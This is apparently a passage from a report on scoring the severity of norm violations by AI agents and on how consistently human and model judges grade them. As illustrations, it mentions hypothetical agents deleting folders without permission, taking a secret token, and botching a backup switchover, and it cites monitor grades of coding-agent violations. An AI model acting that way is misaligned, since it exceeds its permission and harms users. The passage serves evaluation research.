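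*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an example with three equally important goods, X, Y and Z. Ideally, the government would tax none of them, but it cannot remove a 10% tax on Y, so people buy too little Y compared with both X and Z. A tax on Z corrects the balance between Y and Z but upsets the balance between X and Z, and the best compromise is a tax of 4.6%. If the tax on Z is anywhere up to 9.6%, abolishing it lowers welfare, even though the economy then has one tax fewer and so is closer to the ideal.

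The same thing can happen when an agent has a two-step task. Suppose a company tells it to switch off the old backup system and switch on the new one. If it does only the first step, it is one step from compliance, but the company has no backup. If it does neither, it is two steps from compliance, but the old backup still works.

The dosage instruction is a different problem, because a tiny change there makes a huge difference. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, illustrate this with a saver who plans to put an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund but has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, contributing $900 is the best available choice. If it instead pays a single $1,000 bonus for contributions of at least $1,000, contributing $900 earns no bonus, and the saver would do better to keep the money.

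Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that Lipsey and Lancaster's model covers only cases without jumps, where small changes in an option's features make small differences to its value. Getting as close as possible to the ideal looks safest in these cases. An evaluator who has ruled out jumps therefore still has to check for interactions, like the one between the two backup systems.

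The theorem shows only that the second-best option need not resemble the ideal. Hammerton and Patra criticise philosophers who take it to mean that the second-best option cannot resemble the ideal. They contrast two patients. One has a sprained ankle and dry eyes, and should use the ankle rub even if the eye drops are out of stock. The other has one pill for a heart condition and another for the first pill's debilitating side effects, and may be no better off taking just one of them. Distance from the full treatment is a good guide for the first patient because each remedy helps on its own.

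### Comparing two options without an ideal

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, thinks that people often don't need an ideal to compare options. In an example of his that Wiens quotes, a drinker whose favourite is red wine might still choose plain white over a blend of the two, although the blend has more in common with red. Sen (2008) adds in *The Idea of Justice* that people can judge a Picasso against a Dalí without first identifying the perfect picture.

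Sen objects to theories of perfect justice partly because they give only pass/fail verdicts. He compares the United States of 2008, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country after fixing only this problem. Neither society is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into just and unjust puts both in the unjust group. Sen's argument therefore supports grading violations, but not grading them by their distance from full compliance.

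An evaluator who followed Sen would show people two outputs and ask which is the worse violation. This would get the dosage instruction right immediately. But people would have to judge every new pair, and their answers wouldn't show whether either output complied. A distance can score thousands of outputs without further human judgments, so it makes sense to use direct comparisons to test the distance.

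### Building harm into the distance

One reply to the dosage example is that the evaluator picked a bad distance and should use one that reflects harm. An evaluator can always construct such a distance, but doing so is too easy. Suppose the evaluator assigns harm scores of 90 to the dosage instruction, 2 to the mocking reply and 0 to every compliant output, then defines the distance between two outputs as the difference between their scores. The distance to the nearest compliant output is now 90 for the dosage instruction and 2 for the mocking reply.

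This definition is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. It fails only the condition that different outputs must have a positive distance, since two different but equally harmful outputs are at distance 0. In *A semantics for obligations*, Gabbay and Schlechta (2008) allow the same exception when they measure the distance between two situations by the obligations on which they differ. They suggest treating all situations at distance 0 from each other as one if this exception causes trouble.

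The new ranking matches harm only because someone entered the harm scores beforehand. Hammerton and Patra argue more generally that a person who already knows how an option's features determine its value doesn't need to ask how close the option is to the ideal. A perfect fit is no evidence that the distance explains anything, as with the contrived distances that reproduce almost any voting rule.

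A more informative approach is to set weights for kinds of change and then apply them to new outputs, because the weights can then turn out to be wrong. For instance, correcting a reversed instruction might have a weight of 50 and removing a rude word 0.01. A recipe that drops the first word of "Never add salt at this stage" would then get a distance of 50, although the likely harm is only an oversalted meal. The evaluator could add a lower weight for recipes, then an exception for readers on a low-salt diet, and so on. Each exception improves the fit but brings the distance closer to a list of individual harm judgments. Ten weights that put a thousand new outputs in the right order would explain a lot, but a separate weight for each output would explain nothing.

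Measuring something closer to what matters also helps. Wiens quotes the philosopher Robert Goodin's concession that problems of second best arise particularly when people describe options by "surface attributes" instead of the underlying sources of value. The words in a dosage instruction are a surface attribute. If the limit is four tablets, "take five tablets" and "take twelve tablets" each differ from "take four tablets" by one word, but the first exceeds the limit by one tablet and the second by eight. Counting tablets is clearly better than counting words, though the harm may still jump at some dose, as the saver's bonus did at $1,000.

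Hammerton and Patra also defend closeness as a rule of thumb for people who don't know the value of each option. Their example compares societies by whether they hold regular elections, whether people may protest, and how free the press is. If two societies have elections and free protest, the one with the freer press is probably more democratic. But if one lacks elections and the other lacks free protest, we can't rank them by closeness without further beliefs about which matters more. For norms, this would justify calling one output worse than another if it violates at least one norm more and none less, provided that the norms don't interact as the two backup steps do.

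### How people grade norms

Checking a violation score against human judgment has little point unless people share a sense of degree. Logicians who study norms usually work with three categories, prescribed, permitted and prohibited, and have no standard way to say that one prohibition is stronger than another. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies from 2020 that tested whether ordinary English speakers make finer distinctions.

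Online participants ranked or rated expressions for prohibitions, such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden", or for prescriptions, such as "suggested" and "required". If the expressions were only loose synonyms, people would have no reason to agree on their order.

| Study | People analysed | Task | Average correlation between one person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | Rank 23 expressions | 0.76 for prohibitions, 0.60 for prescriptions |
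| 2 | 393 | Rate 10 to 13 expressions from 1 to 10 | 0.75 for both |
| 3 | 196 | Rate 12 or 13 expressions from 1 to 11 | 0.68 for prohibitions, 0.57 for prescriptions |
| 4 | 190 | Rank 8 expressions, then rate them from 1 to 11 | 0.74 to 0.83, depending on the list and task |

These figures include people whose answers ran opposite to the group's. Malle then removed them, which raised the correlations, but removing dissenters from a study of agreement overstates the agreement. The consistency of the order across methods is more persuasive. Average ratings in Study 2 correlated at 0.98 with average ranks in Study 1, and expressions that appeared on two different lists got almost the same rating on both.

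The final scale for prohibitions has five steps, with average ratings of 4.25 for "frowned upon", 5.89 for "objectionable", 7.31 for "unacceptable", 9.47 for "barred" and 10.58 for "forbidden". The steps are clearly separated partly because Malle selected expressions whose averages were clearly distinct. These are also group averages, and two people picked at random agree less closely than the averages suggest.

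Malle measured how strongly a community forbids an act, not how badly someone has broken the rule. A company may forbid an agent to exceed its budget by any amount, but exceeding it by a million euros is a worse violation than exceeding it by one. Norm strength is therefore better evidence for how to weight different norms than for how to measure distance within one norm. Malle expects the strength of a norm to predict how wrong people think it is to violate it, but notes that judgments of actual violations also depend on the outcome, the person's state of mind and even their character, so validating a violation score requires people to compare violations.

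### Whether wrongness comes in degrees

Some philosophers would say that such comparisons can't be about wrongness, because an act is either wrong or it isn't. They would say that a white lie and a murder are both wrong and differ only in seriousness. Others think that wrongness itself has degrees. People readily rate wrongness on a scale when psychologists ask them to, as they routinely do, but this does not settle the dispute, since people may be rating seriousness.

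In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) considers whether one unjust society can be more unjust than another, and thinks that little depends on the answer. Readers who see injustice as all or nothing can replace "degrees of injustice" with "degrees of severity" without affecting his arguments. The same substitution works for norm violations, with a pass/fail verdict for whether the act was wrong and a score for how serious it was.

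It matters much more whether there is a line between compliance and violation at all. If acts were only better or worse than each other, there would be no compliant set to measure distance from. Estlund rejects this view for justice because it would make "slavery is unjust" meaningless, and one could say only that a society with slavery is less just than some other society.

Estlund attributes a milder position to Sen, based on a 2006 article. In this view, the line may exist but theorists should work without it, since people need only comparisons to choose between options. Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that comparisons are enough for choosing, but he replies that firm convictions, such as the conviction that slavery is unjust, are an important source of those comparisons.

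His argument is about societies, but it applies fairly well to a panel of graders. The graders may be more certain that an agent broke a rule by taking a secret token than about which of two similar violations is worse. Their verdicts on whether outputs violate a norm already determine part of the ranking, because any output that violates the norm is further from compliance than one that satisfies it.

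### Four tests for a violation score

At a minimum, the score must be 0 for every compliant output and for no other. To check this, an evaluator needs outputs that people have judged compliant or not without using the score, including many close to the boundary between the two. Embedding distance fails this requirement because it gives a score above 0 to compliant answers that are unlike any of the examples. The temporal-logic margin also fails, because it is 0 for an output exactly at a strict limit, even though that output is a violation.

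Adding a breach should also never improve the score. Gabbay and Schlechta define one situation as better than another if it satisfies more obligations, where "more" can mean either a greater number or everything the other satisfies and something else besides. Under the second, stricter meaning, someone who only posts a letter and someone who only waters the flowers are unranked, but both do better than someone who does neither. The test needs only the stricter meaning, because the evaluator adds a breach to an output, leaves everything else unchanged and recalculates the score.

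The number of broken norms, the sum of the distances and the largest distance all pass. The average severity per violation fails, because adding a needless message of size 1 to an unauthorised deletion of size 7 lowers the average from 7 to 4.

An accurate measure of harm can also fail this test. An agent that switches off the old backup but forgets to switch on the new one commits one breach. If it also forgets to switch off the old backup, it commits two breaches, but the harm disappears. The score should then rise if it is meant to measure compliance and fall if it is meant to measure harm. The test is useful here mainly because it requires the evaluator to decide which of these the score represents.

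The score should also stay about the same when rewording an answer changes neither its meaning nor its effects. This should also hold when an agent does the same thing with different commands. Suppose a user would have refused permission to delete a folder, and removing a deletion from the log adds 5 to the score. An agent that deletes the folder with one command scores 5, while one that deletes the folder's 100 files one by one scores 500, although the result is identical. The evaluator should also check that nearly identical wording gets very different scores when the meaning differs, using pairs like the dosage instruction with and without "never".

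A correct pass/fail verdict passes all three tests because it is 0 only for compliant outputs, can't improve when the output gets worse, and ignores wording. These tests can therefore reveal a bad graded score, but they can't show that grading is worthwhile.

To check that a larger distance means a worse violation, the evaluator needs to show people pairs of outputs that both violate the norm, ask which is worse, and measure how often the output they choose has the larger distance. The instructions should specify whether "worse" refers to harm, blame or something else, or different people will answer different questions. Both outputs in each pair fail a pass/fail test, so choosing between them from that verdict alone means guessing, which would match people's choices 50% of the time on average.

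The evaluator must set aside some outputs while choosing the score's weights and other parameters, then test the score only on pairs of those outputs. If the evaluator set aside pairs instead, the same output could appear in one pair used for tuning and another used for testing. The number of test pairs also limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate the score's agreement with people. If a score agrees with people on 140 of 200 independent pairs, or 70%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 76%.

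That result should also be compared with human agreement and a simple baseline. If two people agree on only 75% of pairs, 70% is close to the best any score could do. If calling the longer output worse gets 68%, the distance has added almost nothing. Random pairs may also contain few cases like the dosage instruction, so the evaluator should add pairs in which a very harmful output needs only a small repair, and report the results on them separately.

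### What an order allows

Even perfect agreement on such pairs would show only that the score orders violations correctly. Estlund distinguishes three kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, an interval scale also lets us compare the gaps between values, and a ratio scale adds a natural zero, so that one amount can be twice another, as with weights or salaries.

| Statement | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
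|---|---|---|---|
| Output A is worse than output B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D | No | Yes | Yes |
| System J is worse on average than system K | No | Yes | Yes |
| A is twice as bad as B | No | No | Yes |

A violation score has a zero by definition, but that doesn't make it a ratio scale, because the scores above zero may give only an order. The kind of scale also depends on what the number represents. The number of edits a reply needs is a ratio scale for the amount of repair, since 150 edits are 150 times as many as one. But the dosage example shows that the number of edits doesn't even rank replies correctly by harm.

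Malle leaves open whether his scale is ordinal or interval. Either way, ratios between ratings are unreliable because they depend on where the scale starts. "Forbidden" has 1.8 times the rating of "objectionable", but the factor would be about 2 if the scale had started at 0 instead of 1.

This does the most harm when an evaluator takes averages. Suppose graders use Malle's words to describe five violations by each of two systems. They call two of System J's violations "objectionable" and three "barred", and they call four of System K's "unacceptable" and one "forbidden". If the evaluator numbers the five words from 1 to 5, J averages 3.2 and K averages 3.4, so K looks worse. If the evaluator uses Malle's average ratings instead, J averages 8.04 and K averages 7.96, so J looks worse. Both sets of numbers put the words in the same order, so the order alone gives no reason to prefer either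 set.

The evaluator can still report the share of violations at or above each step:

| Violations rated at least | System J | System K |
|---|---|---|
| Objectionable | 100% | 100% |
| Unacceptable | 60% | 100% |
| Barred | 60% | 20% |
| Forbidden | 0% | 20% |

If one system's share were at least as high as the other's on every row, its average would be at least as bad however the evaluator numbered the steps. Here J has the higher share on some rows and K on others, so the order does not rank them. The evaluator could also compare medians, which are "barred" for J and "unacceptable" for K, but the median does not reflect K's one forbidden act.

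OpenAI's results for its coding agents are close to a clear case. At every grade other than 2, GPT-6 Astra's share of tasks at that grade or above was no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the same was true at grade 2, Astra did better however the grades are numbered.

Decisions under uncertainty also need more than a ranking. In Estlund's example, a reformer chooses between a certain improvement in justice and a 50% chance of one twice as large. The two options are equally good only if "twice as large" means something, which it doesn't on an ordinal scale. Likewise, suppose a developer has time for only one of two fixes. The first is certain to turn a grade 2 violation into a grade 1, and the second has a 50% chance of turning a grade 4 into a grade 2. Treating the grades as amounts gives each fix an expected gain of 1, but this tie comes entirely from how the grades are numbered.

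The evaluator can learn about the gaps between the words only by asking people. For J and K, a useful question is whether one "objectionable" and one "barred" act are together worse than two "unacceptable" ones. If people consistently say yes, and the severity of separate acts adds up, then the step from "unacceptable" to "barred" is larger than the step from "objectionable" to "unacceptable", and numbering the words from 1 to 5 understates it.

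## How consistently people and model judges assign grades

A person's view of which violation is worse, or a model judge's grade from 0 to 4, is of little use if another grader would disagree. Graders can also agree and all be wrong, but that is a separate problem of validity. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that graders agree more often when they have fewer grades to choose from. Part of that increase is purely mathematical, because some common measures of agreement rise whenever an evaluator merges two grades.

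### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same label, and it depends heavily on how common each label is. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with six people 86.7% of the time on whether answers contained a particular violation. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), two counselling experts labelled chatbots' replies in simulated therapy sessions as harmful or not, and a model judge agreed with one of them 86.8% of the time. The two rates are nearly equal, but the published figures for *MHSafeEval* imply that this expert called 82 of 91 replies harmful, so a judge that answered "harmful" every time would have agreed with the expert on 90% of them.

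Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the graders would agree if they assigned labels at random but kept their overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the counselling expert, expected agreement is 80.4%, so kappa is only 0.33. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa is 0.71.

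Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of graders. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares models' judgments of the same answers in six languages. On questions about regulated fields such as finance, the Command-A model's safety labels matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but alpha was 0.09. When nearly every label is the same, a few mismatches can bring alpha close to 0. The paper warns that alpha can understate consistency in such cases, so it reports both figures.

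Macro F1 compares a judge's labels with a reference, usually a person's labels. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's uses that the judge also made. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

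Researchers often measure agreement on numerical grades with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The absolute-agreement version divides the variance between outputs by the total variance, which also includes differences between graders and leftover error. The ICC is therefore higher when the outputs differ more, even if the graders are no better. A test set that mixes harmless and catastrophic answers will give a higher ICC than one with only moderately bad answers.

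Averaging over graders also raises the ICC. If a single grader's ICC is *r*, the average of *k* graders has an ICC of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If twelve graders each have an ICC of 0.5, their average has an ICC of 0.92. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average of nine people's ratings had an ICC of 0.996, but the individuals already agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. The single-grader ICC is the relevant figure for a safety evaluation that uses one grader per output.

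### What merging grades does to the numbers

When an evaluator merges two grades, raw agreement can rise but can't fall, even though no grader has changed their mind. Labels that matched before still match, and labels that differed only because one grader chose the first grade and another chose the second now match too.

Counts published in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) show the effect on the other measures. Two model judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 answers to harmful requests as "refuse", "partial" or "comply". Larsen reports 89.1% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.62 with three labels. The other figures below are calculated from the counts, with Haiku as the reference for macro F1.

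| Measure | Three labels | "Partial" counted as "comply" | "Partial" counted as "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89.1% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Counting "partial" as either "comply" or "refuse" raises raw agreement and macro F1, but kappa rises with "comply" and falls with "refuse". Counting "partial" as "refuse" removes the judges' most common disagreement, the 1,580 answers that Llama labelled "refuse" and Haiku labelled "partial". It also lowers kappa, because it leaves so few "comply" labels that the judges would agree on 87% of answers by chance.

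Ordinary kappa uses the discrete distance between labels, so it treats confusing "refuse" with "comply" the same as confusing "refuse" with "partial". Linearly weighted kappa counts the steps between the labels instead. For these judges it is 0.66, which lies between the kappas for the two merged versions. It must lie between them because it is an average of the kappas at all possible cut-offs, with more weight on those where chance would produce more disagreement. It is such an average because the number of steps between two labels equals the number of cut-offs that separate them.

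So by this measure, at least one of the verdicts that an evaluator could derive from a graded scale is no more consistent than the scale itself. If a verdict has a higher kappa than the scale, its cut-off is better than average, so another cut-off must be worse than average. This applies only to verdicts made by merging existing grades. Graders might judge differently if asked for a verdict from the start.

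### Two grades or three

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents that write research reports, found the largest gain in agreement from using fewer grades. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks. Nine experts and three model judges then decided whether each of 303 reports satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy the criteria for its task. Macro F1 between the judges and the experts was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two.

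Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish the reports, but their experiment doesn't show that judges assess reports more accurately when they have fewer options. They produced the two-grade labels by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", and Larsen's counts show that merging alone can raise macro F1 by 0.08 or 0.16. Guessing also scores higher with fewer labels. A judge that guessed, but used each label as often as the experts did, would score about 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. On a scale where this guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, two grades still do better, with an average of 0.46 compared with 0.32 for three.

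The wording of the criteria had an effect of similar size. Adding short examples raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.04, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 0.15 to 0.22. The three agents were in the same order with two grades as with three.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety. Its judge and human annotators agreed more when choosing between safe and unsafe than when using a finer scale. Kappa for the two-way choice was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. Some of this gap may also come from the measure, because unweighted Cohen's kappa counts near misses as full disagreements.

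### Scales from 0 to 5, 10 or 100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected new grades for each scale instead of merging old ones. Twelve graduate students and six models graded 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Li and colleagues compared the students' average grade for each item with the models' average.

| Items | ICC, 0–5 | ICC, 0–10 | ICC, 0–100 |
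|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Quality of chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

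The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Its overall lead over 0–100 is only 0.013, which could easily be due to chance with 150 items. The type of task mattered much more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC ranged from 0.517 for chatbot answers to 0.905 for sentence similarity, while switching scales within a benchmark changed it by at most 0.16.

We can't tell from this experiment whether fewer grades are better. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so someone grading from 0 to 5 could make distinctions as fine as someone grading from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues tested the numerical range, and none of their scales was pass/fail.

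Individual graders also differ more than the averages suggest. The panel of 12 people had an ICC of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, which corresponds to about 0.65 for a single person. The six models had an ICC of 0.944, which corresponds to about 0.74 for a single model. An evaluator who uses only one grader should expect less agreement than the table shows.

### Labels that change between runs

A label can also change because the tested model gives a different answer to the same request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and collected 20 answers per request from each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). He counted a request as a flip if the 20 labels were not all the same.

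With three labels, 24.9% of requests flipped. The rate fell to 17.8% when "partial" counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Merging labels can only remove flips, so only the size of the fall is informative. Counting "partial" as refusal produced the fewest flips but also the lowest kappa between Larsen's two judges. If almost every answer gets the same label, the label rarely changes, but it also provides little information about the answer.

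To find out how many flips come from the judge, Larsen looked at requests for which a model gave exactly the same answer with all five seeds at temperature 0. Haiku still gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and for 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at that temperature were therefore due to the judge alone. The true number is probably higher, because the check leaves out requests where the wording of the answers varied even slightly.

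Flips were most common where the norm was unclear. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. An evaluator could write a clearer rule on copyright instead of removing the middle label.

Collecting more answers also helps. For the same model, one answer matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of requests, three answers did so for 95.1%, and ten for 97.8%. This reduces random variation without dropping the third label, but it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

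### Lenient judges stay lenient

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of bias using proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level mathematics problems. Forty-eight experts and seven model judges graded the proofs on a six-step scale from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of those the experts had failed.

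Gonzalez and colleagues also gave the judges strict pass/fail instructions and found the same pattern of leniency, so the six-step scale was not the cause. A judge that overlooks a gap in a proof will do so on either scale.

A judge can also have a pass rate similar to the experts' and still misgrade many proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' rate. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, and the two kinds of error largely cancelled out. An evaluator cannot correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from a judge's scores, because the error can vary by field. DeepSeek-V3's average grade was up to 0.20 too high in one field of mathematics and 0.14 too low in complex analysis.

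Yes-or-no questions did not help by themselves in a safety setting either. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, collected 800 chatbot replies to people in crisis. Human annotators scored each reply on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it checked for a risk of suicide, and added up the points. GPT-4o then scored the same replies in three ways:

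| GPT-4o's method | Correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|
| One overall grade from 0 to 5 | 0.27 |
| Five yes-or-no criteria | 0.15 |
| Five yes-or-no criteria, with examples of experts' reasoning | 0.48 |

The plain checklist did worst, even though it had the same format as the human scores. Showing the judge how experts reason produced the large improvement, but GPT-4o still tended to give higher scores than the human annotators did.

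### Disagreement about what counts as harm

In their study of simulated therapy, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and it erred towards strictness. It graded the severity of each reply from 1 to 5, and they counted grades of 2 and above as harmful. Its kappa was 0.33 with the first expert, 0.39 with the second, and 0.34 when a reply counted as harmful only if both experts had called it harmful. The published figures imply that the judge marked as harmful 5 of the 9 replies that the first expert considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that the second considered harmless.

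The cut-off may explain some of this. The judge's instructions describe grade 2 as "Minimal Concern", which many people would not call harmful, so a cut-off of 3 might have matched the experts better. The experts also seem to have had different standards, since the first called 90% of the replies harmful and the second 74%.

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave the same verdict as GPT-4o-mini on only 41% to 62% of replies, depending on which chatbot had written them. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the chatbots behaved. Those differences can explain why agreement varied by chatbot, but not why the two judges disagreed so often about the same reply.

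Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that consistency also depends on the subject. Six judges gave yes-or-no safety labels to answers and their translations. For requests about violence and similar topics, alpha across languages ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. For regulated advice, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 among the five judges whose labels varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges were more permissive. The judges disagree about the norm itself, so a finer or coarser scale would not settle the disagreement.

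When the question is specific, model judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA*, which used yes-or-no labels, kappa was 0.76 between pairs of people and 0.71 between the judge and people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used severity grades from 1 to 5 on 80 examples and found that two model judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. Both results come from small samples.

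### Panels of model judges

Evaluators often combine several judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more often than not and voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether this works for nine models from seven developers.

The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

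effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

If *k* judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of *c*, their panel is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation where the same judges voted independently. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of these labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of these unanimous labels would have been wrong. People may have been divided on some of the 29 items, but the judges' errors were still strongly correlated on items where at least 80% of people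 agreed.

Using fewer labels didn't make the judges more independent. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes on the main task, and to 2.5 and 2.0 on two tasks with only two possible answers. Asking them to reason step by step on the main task lowered the figure to 1.9.

Evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations provided about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes.

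Correlated errors among model judges weaken any definition of compliance that relies on a panel of models. If ten model judges have errors as correlated as those Kohli measured, they are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and acceptance by eight of them may reflect a single shared error. Correlation also weakens the likelihood argument for the Kemeny rule, which assumes independent errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, although this estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable.

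### From these tasks to safety evaluation

The evidence that agreement depends on the task and the rubric is stronger than the evidence that it depends on the number of grades. The clearest gains from fewer grades came from merging labels after they had been assigned, and the results on proofs and crisis replies show that asking for yes-or-no answers doesn't remove a judge's bias. Most of the model judges are older than the models developers use now, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

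Several of the tasks differ from grading a violation's severity. A proof is either valid or invalid, and "partially satisfied" describes how much of a criterion a report meets, not how much damage it could do. Most of the experiments also used short texts, whereas a grader who reads an hour of an agent's actions has to find the violation before assessing its severity, and may miss it.

Serious violations are also much rarer in deployment than in these test sets. OpenAI's monitor graded roughly 0.1% of coding tasks 3 or above. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tasks contain a serious violation, and a judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its raw agreement with the correct labels is 99%, but 999 of its 1,099 flags are false alarms and its kappa is only 0.17. On a test set split evenly between violations and harmless outputs, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.99.

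A direct test would randomly assign graders to a pass/fail question or a severity scale and give both groups the same outputs. These should include enough serious violations to compare the upper grades. The results should include the kappa at every cut-off, the weighted kappa for the scale and the agreement between people. If graders using the pass/fail question agreed more than those using the scale did at the equivalent cut-off, merging labels could not explain the difference.

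## Choosing between a grade and a pass/fail verdict

Even if graders apply a severity scale as consistently as they answer a pass/fail question, an evaluator still has to choose between the two. An evaluator usually needs fewer tests with grades to show that one system is better than another, but pass/fail verdicts are easier to check and enforce.

### How much information a cut-off discards

Suppose an evaluator wants to check for a small difference between the average violation scores of a new model and the old one. If the scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ and the grader makes no errors, the average grade over *n* outputs has variance σ²/*n*.

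With verdicts, the evaluator sees only the share *p* of outputs above the cut-off, and the variance of this share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. They then have to work back from the share to the average. Let *h* be the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. When the average rises by a small amount δ, the share rises by about *h*δ/σ, so the evaluator multiplies the change in the share by σ/*h* to estimate δ. This multiplies the variance by σ²/*h*². Dividing the variance with grades by the variance with verdicts gives:

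information kept = *h*² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

At the median, *p* is 1/2 and *h* is 1/√(2π), so the result is 2/π, or about 64%. It falls quickly as violations become rarer:

| Share of outputs above the cut-off | Information kept | Verdicts needed to match one grade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 7% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 88 |

When only 1% of outputs fail, almost every verdict is a pass, and a pass doesn't show how close the output came to failing. Using three grades recovers much of this lost information. If the highest and lowest grades each cover 27% of outputs, the three grades keep 81% of the information.

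A high cut-off can greatly increase the number of tasks needed to tell two models apart, as OpenAI's simulated coding tasks show. If we treat the tasks as independent, about 315 per model are enough for the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in flags of any grade to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The difference in flags at grade 3 or above needs about 15,000 tasks per model to reach the same threshold.

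However, the 315 tasks mostly compare minor faults, so they show which model is more dangerous only if models with more minor faults also have more serious ones. This is built into the formula, which moves the whole bell curve at once. But Claude Mythos Preview rarely failed, and Anthropic still thought it riskier than earlier models.

An evaluator can also gain information by making the test harder. After its older tests became too easy to distinguish between recent models, OpenAI built new ones from conversations its existing models had handled badly. This moves the failure rate towards 50%, where each pass/fail verdict gives the most information. But as OpenAI points out, the failure rate then no longer describes ordinary use.

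### When grades lose their advantage

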